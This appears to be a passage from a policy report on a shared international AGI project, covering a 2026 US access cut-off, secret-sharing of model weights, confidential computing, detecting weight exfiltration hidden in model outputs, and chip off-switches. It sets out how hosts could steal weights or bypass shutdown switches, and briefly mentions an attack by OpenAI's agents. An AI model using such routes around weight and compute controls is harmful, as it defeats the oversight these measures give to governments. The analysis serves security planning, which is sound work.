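The June order affected America's allies as much as its rivals. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and NATO were among the organisations that lost their access through Project Glasswing without notice, according to The Next Web (2026). The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". Bertuzzi (2026) reported that the European Commission had begun assessing the consequences for EU users. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the order as a further step towards making such cut-offs normal.

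The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* connects the episode to EU plans to depend less on American technology. Leicht goes further, arguing that no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI because officials did not seriously consider the effects abroad. He still thinks the best option for most countries is to secure access through deals backed by mutual dependence.

In a shared AI project, members would want the host to promise continued access. They would notice a complete cut-off within seconds because their requests would fail, but a partial cut-off would be easier to hide. The host might slow some members' service, which they could detect by regularly timing identical test requests. It might also switch them to a weaker model, which an inspector with the true model could detect by comparing outputs, as Karvonen and colleagues did.

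But no test today can prove what the host will do next year. Members can check only who has the power to stop the model, what would limit that power, and how well they would cope if it were stopped.

The host's government would have to make the promise, because one from the company that runs the model would not be enough. Anthropic objected publicly to the June order but complied the same day, as any company facing criminal penalties probably would. The government's promise should preferably be in a treaty that also binds its export control officials. Members could then read the host's laws and check whether any minister could still suspend access alone, as Lutnick did.

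The host also needs some emergency powers. If it finds thousands of accounts copying the model, it should be able to block them immediately. The charter could allow immediate blocks on individual accounts but require 30 days' notice and an independent finding before the host cuts off a whole member. The June order lasted 18 days, so with 30 days' notice it might never have taken effect. If a flaw is too dangerous to wait that long, the charter could let the host suspend the model for everyone, including its own citizens.

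Such a rule would give the host a reason to fix the problem quickly. The June shutdown also affected American users, and within two days more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. American organisations were the first to regain access, starting on 26 June. Foreign governments could check whether the host country's public had lost access, but would find it much harder to check whether its intelligence agencies had.

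Members can reduce the damage in advance. Brookings recommends that middle powers make their software portable between suppliers, keep open-weight models as a fallback and agree on reciprocal commitments. It warns against threatening to cut off the chipmaking equipment that Europe and Asia supply, but says mutual dependence gives all sides a reason for restraint.

These preparations are much easier to verify than the host's intentions. A member could switch its services to the fallback model for a day every few months and count how many stopped working. Greenberg Traurig notes that changing models may require new checks on data handling and customer contracts, so the member should finish those before an emergency. If this test showed that hospitals or power companies could not manage with the weaker model, the member would have good reason to ask for a share of control over the joint model's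 weights.

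## Dividing control of model weights and data centres among members

MacAskill's plan for a US-led project, published by Forethought, would give every founding member some control over the model weights and the data centres. The project would encrypt the joint model's weights and divide them among the nine founding members, so that nobody could unlock them unless six members agreed. The leaders of all nine countries would also have access to switches that shut down the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. Both measures are meant to guard against an American takeover, for example if the US government seized the data centres once the project had built AGI. MacAskill's draft treaty does not include either measure.

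### How six of nine founders could share a secret

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests using Shamir's secret sharing, a standard cryptographic method. The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while a single point could lie on any number of lines.

Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A computer picks a line that starts at 7 and rises by a random amount, here 3, at each step:

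y = 7 + 3x

The holders receive the line's heights at steps 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. The first two holders can see that the line rises by 3 per step, so they subtract 3 from 10 to get the secret, 7. The first holder alone knows only that the line is at 10 at step 1, so it could have started at 7 and risen by 3, or started at 2 and risen by 8. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which every possible secret remains equally likely to someone with too few shares.

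For six of nine founders, a curve replaces the line:

y = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

The secret, s, is the constant term of a degree-five polynomial whose other five coefficients are random. Six points on the curve determine it, but any five are consistent with every possible value of s. Each of the nine founders gets one point. Any six founders can then recover the secret, any four can block the rest by refusing, and the secret remains recoverable if up to three lose their points.

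This arrangement ignores the size of each founder's investment. The United States could not unlock the weights alone, but six of the other eight founders could unlock them without it, and it would probably object to that. The project could instead split the secret into two parts, both needed to unlock the weights. It would give one part to the United States and share the other among the remaining eight founders so that any five of them could recover it. Unlocking would still take six founders, including the United States. But the United States could then lock everyone else out by withholding its part.

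### Splitting the key or the file

The secret could be the weights file itself or a short key that decrypts it. Simply cutting the file into nine pieces would be worse than either, because each piece would reveal a ninth of the model and losing one would damage the whole. With secret sharing, each share is as large as the secret, so nine shares of a one-terabyte file would total nine terabytes. If the project splits a key instead, each founder holds about 32 bytes, and the project can keep backups of the encrypted file in several places.

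A key's small size also makes it easier to steal. Anyone who sees the assembled key can write it down and use it to open every copy of that encrypted file, whereas someone who reassembles the weights has to get a terabyte of data out of the building. The project should therefore guard the encrypted file as well, and use a new key for each version of the model. The founders should generate the key jointly, because a single party that created it would know it from the start.

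### From training to deletion

Divided keys are much more useful at some stages of a model's life than at others:

| Stage | Where the weights are | What divided keys control |
|---|---|---|
| Training | On the chips, changing at every step | At most, whether the run starts |
| Storage | In an encrypted file | Who can read the file |
| Unlocking | Moving from the file to chips at one site | Whether, when and where this happens |
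| Running | In the memory of the site's chips | Nothing more, unless the chips enforce it |
| Updating | On the chips, as a new version | The saved file of the new version |
| Deletion | In every copy, known or unknown | Encrypted copies only |

During training there is no finished model file to lock. The joint run described earlier would save its state 50,000 times, and the last few thousand saved states would be almost as valuable as the finished model. In the three-country example, each site would probably also hold a full copy of the model while working on it. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* mentions requiring several parties to sign cryptographically before a frontier run can begin, which would divide control from the start. Ansari rates this as speculative. No prototype exists, and its designers still have to decide what happens if a party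 doesn't respond.

Divided keys work best for storing and unlocking a finished model. Before releasing their key shares, the founders could send inspectors to the site and agree on what it may do with the model. But they make this decision only once, and the site can keep using the unlocked weights after the founders change their minds unless something else stops it.

The inconvenience of approving restarts would also weaken the arrangement. Chips lose the contents of their memory when they lose power, so a site has to reload the weights whenever it restarts a machine. Officials from six governments will not want to approve every restart, especially at night. The operators would probably ask for a key that stays at the site, which would let the host use the weights without the other members' approval.

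Deletion works well for encrypted copies. If four founders destroy their shares, the five remaining shares are too few to decrypt any copy, including copies that nobody knows about. Each founder can be sure only that it destroyed its own share, so a founder that wants the model deleted needs three others it can trust. Destroying shares doesn't help with weights that someone has already decrypted, because no test can prove that the host kept no copy.

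### When the guard is also the suspect

Once the weights are unlocked on chips in one country, every member depends on that country's security. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) summarises a RAND scale with five security levels. A site at level 1 can probably stop amateurs, one at level 3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and one at level 5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions.

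Most frontier developers are well short of level 5. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some have committed to protecting their weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. Securing the hardware supply chain and the buildings would probably take years, according to the report.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes what the highest security level would require. The weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", groups of machines cut off from outside networks except through controlled connections that limit how much data can leave. For example, a limit of about a quarter of a megabit per second would mean that a one-terabyte model took about a year to leak. Each enclave must be in a single building, and no network may connect it directly to another enclave. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media. The three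 countries' joint run could hardly meet these requirements, because its sites exchange updates constantly. The standard lists training across several locations as a key open question.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's finding that, without government help, developers may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights. This is a good reason to involve the government in a national project. In a shared project, however, the other members may fear the host government that supplies the guards. Stronger security would then keep out spies from non-member countries but do little to stop the host, and it would make the host's actions harder for the other members to see.

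### Confidential computing

Confidential computing might let members keep some control while the model runs. The hardware encrypts or otherwise protects data while the chips use them, so that whoever runs the machine cannot read them. It also produces an attestation, a signed report of the software that has started. Each founder could set its own computer to release its share of the key only to chips whose attestation shows the approved software. The protected hardware would then assemble the key without any person seeing it. Restarts would also no longer be a problem, because the founders' computers could approve them automatically.

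Three studies have measured how much this protection slows the work. Asad and Grunseid (2026), who both work for Confidential.ai, compared the speed of the same machine with the protection on and off in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They did not test whether the protection holds. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested a rented cloud machine with one H100 chip in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) also tested the H100 in *Confidential LLM Inference*.

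| Study | Chips | Work | Cost of the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One to eight B200s | Answering requests, tuned software | About 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Answering requests, standard software | About 35–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training with 16-bit numbers | About 10–13% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Answering requests | 15–17% less output |
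| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Answering requests | 4–8% less output |

Wang and colleagues report drops of 17.7% and 21.1% for their two models, but they divide the difference by the slower, protected speed. The figures in the table use the normal speed instead. The results vary so much partly because of software. Asad and Grunseid found that most of the slowdown on a single chip came from the way standard programs schedule their work, and they could remove it. The slowdown in training comes from encrypting the data that chips send to one another, and software changes cannot remove that.

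A 10–13% slowdown would be acceptable for the joint run. It is also about as much as the suspected country has fallen behind in the three-country example, so that country might be slow simply because only it had switched the protection on. Inspectors should check this setting before they suspect a secret training run. The slowdown might well be greater for 100,000 chips than for eight. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines, but they note that the protection blocks the fast direct route for this traffic and sends the data through each machine's main processor instead.

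Security is a bigger concern than speed. Researchers have repeatedly found ways around protections of this kind, and a government with the machines in its own building has more time and equipment for such attacks than an ordinary cloud company. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a dedicated "secure weight module" for sites where today's protected hardware isn't secure enough, such as those used for highly sensitive national security work. The attestations also depend on signing keys that go back to the manufacturers, which in these tests were Intel and NVIDIA. The other founders would therefore be relying on two American companies when they checked whether the American government was complying.

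*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a stronger measure, in which each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor. This processor would encrypt the weights before they left the enclosure and could allow only specified other devices to decrypt them. A group of states could set the rules together. According to the paper, early versions may have to compromise on security. Ansari thinks hardware that reveals tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, is a more realistic standard than hardware that nobody can break into. The members would then know if the host had opened the enclosure, though perhaps only after it had copied the weights.

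### Checking what leaves in the answers

A thief who controls the server could also hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. To detect this, Rinberg and colleagues had a second server run the same kind of check that Karvonen and colleagues used to spot a substituted model. At about 98% of positions, only one token was a plausible result of honest computation, which leaves little room for hidden data. In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, they calculated that a thief trying to avoid detection would be limited to hiding data in less than 0.5% of the traffic.

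This limit would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model that sends out roughly a terabyte a day from about one day to more than 200. The benefit shrinks as traffic grows. At 70 terabytes a day, 0.5% of the traffic would leak the model in about three days, which is close to the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues calculated for 200,000 busy chips. The checks take fairly little computing time because the second server can process a finished answer all at once, typically three to ten times faster than generating it token by token.

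Rinberg and colleagues report that as few as two tokens, rather than the 300 mentioned earlier, are enough to detect a substituted model if the operator supplies short fingerprints of the model's internal calculations.

These checks work much better against hackers than against a host government. The host could carry a drive out of the building instead of hiding the weights in answers, and it could falsify the results if it ran the second server. The other members should therefore run that server, and their guards should search people as they leave. Rinberg and colleagues describe the method as one part of a larger defence.

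Guarding the weights also doesn't prevent distillation. The campaigns that American agencies described in September targeted GPT, Gemini and Grok as well as Claude, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

### What a shut-off switch would stop

A data centre without power cannot train or run anything. Scher and Thiergart point out that other countries could probably confirm a shutdown by checking the site's power draw, known backup generators and perhaps thermal images. They advise against putting other important computing in the same building, since a shutdown would stop that too. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers shutdown fairly straightforward if the AI systems exist only in data centres, but possibly unachievable once they have spread elsewhere.

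A foreign leader's shutdown switch for a data centre works only as long as the host country leaves it connected. If American soldiers took over a data centre in Texas, they could cut the control line and keep the power on.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes chips that need repeated permission to keep working, so cutting them off from the outside world would eventually stop them. Thousands of small circuits on each chip would send out random numbers, and each circuit would wait for a signed licence matching its number. The licence would allow a certain amount of work, after which the circuit would block part of the chip until the next licence arrived. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100's area, and an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip.

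Petrie designed this off-switch mainly to withstand a secret billion-dollar effort by a non-state group, and treats a state that holds the chips as a harder case. Ansari finds that such off-switches still need research and have no working prototype, so the project's first data centres would probably not have them.

Petrie suggests making licences valid for days, so that a broken connection does not stop legitimate work, but a longer licence also gives a host that seizes the chips more time to use them. A host that seized 100,000 chips just after receiving a one-week licence could do about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP at the speed assumed earlier, or run the finished model for a week.

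### Who could misuse the switches

MacAskill doesn't say whether a single leader could shut down the data centres. If any one of the nine could, and each had a 1% chance per year of doing so by mistake or in bad faith, the chance of at least one such shutdown would be about 9% a year. A leader might also threaten a shutdown to win an unrelated trade dispute. But if all nine had to agree, the United States could protect itself by refusing.

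Requiring six founders to sign each licence would be a reasonable compromise, because any four could then stop the chips by withholding their signatures. But Petrie warns that the chips would stop working permanently if someone destroyed all the signing keys, so the project would need well-guarded backup keys in several countries.

According to Ansari, the main objection to remote shutdown is political, because many states would not accept that much foreign power over their computers. MacAskill concedes that the United States might refuse. He mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. This should work well for chips on the founder's own soil, where the United States could not easily interfere. The other eight founders could then remove up to half of the project's compute, though this would be expensive, since 100,000 H100s cost about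 $3 billion at 2025 prices.

None of these switches would erase a copy of the weights, and the United States has plenty of chips outside the project on which it could run one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly argues that a country willing to break the rules openly would move its work to chips without hardware controls. The switches would be more useful during training, when the host would have to take a great many chips away from other customers to finish the run. That would be slow and hard to hide, which would give the other founders some time to respond.

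### One host, several hosts or everyone

The Oxford Martin School report considers agreements to pool resources verifiable today, because shared institutions usually give their members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the resources. It expresses less confidence that agreements to transfer resources can be verified, since the recipient cannot easily prove what it will do with them. A shared project with one jointly run data centre mostly pools resources, but giving a member its own copy of the weights is a transfer.

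If the model is hosted at a single site, the project has only one building to guard, and the other members can concentrate their inspectors there. But the host can cut everyone else off or seize the model. The project could choose a small neutral country as host, which would have few other chips on which to run stolen weights. Such a country might struggle to secure the model adequately, though, and larger members could pressure it.

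With several hosts, no single government could cut off the rest. But each additional site would be another place where someone could steal the weights. If each site had an independent 2% chance of a theft each year, the annual chance of at least one theft would be 17% with nine sites. Any host could also leave the project and take its copy of the weights with it.

The proposed hardware guarantees could remove some of these disadvantages. Each member would receive a copy of the model that ran only on approved devices in its own country. The project could not withdraw the copy or read the member's requests, and the member could not extract the weights or remove the model's safeguards. This would suit a ministry worried about a sudden cut-off like the one in June, but it requires hardware that can withstand tampering by the government that holds it.

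Publishing the weights would solve the cut-off problem without new hardware, but the rules on who may hold or use the model would no longer apply. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, acknowledged the risks of open release in a July letter but argued against banning it, partly because defenders need capable models too. Hugging Face, for example, used open-weight models to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on closed models blocked the work.

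MacAskill seems right to treat releasing model weights as a major decision, because the founders could never reverse it, although they could keep the next version closed.
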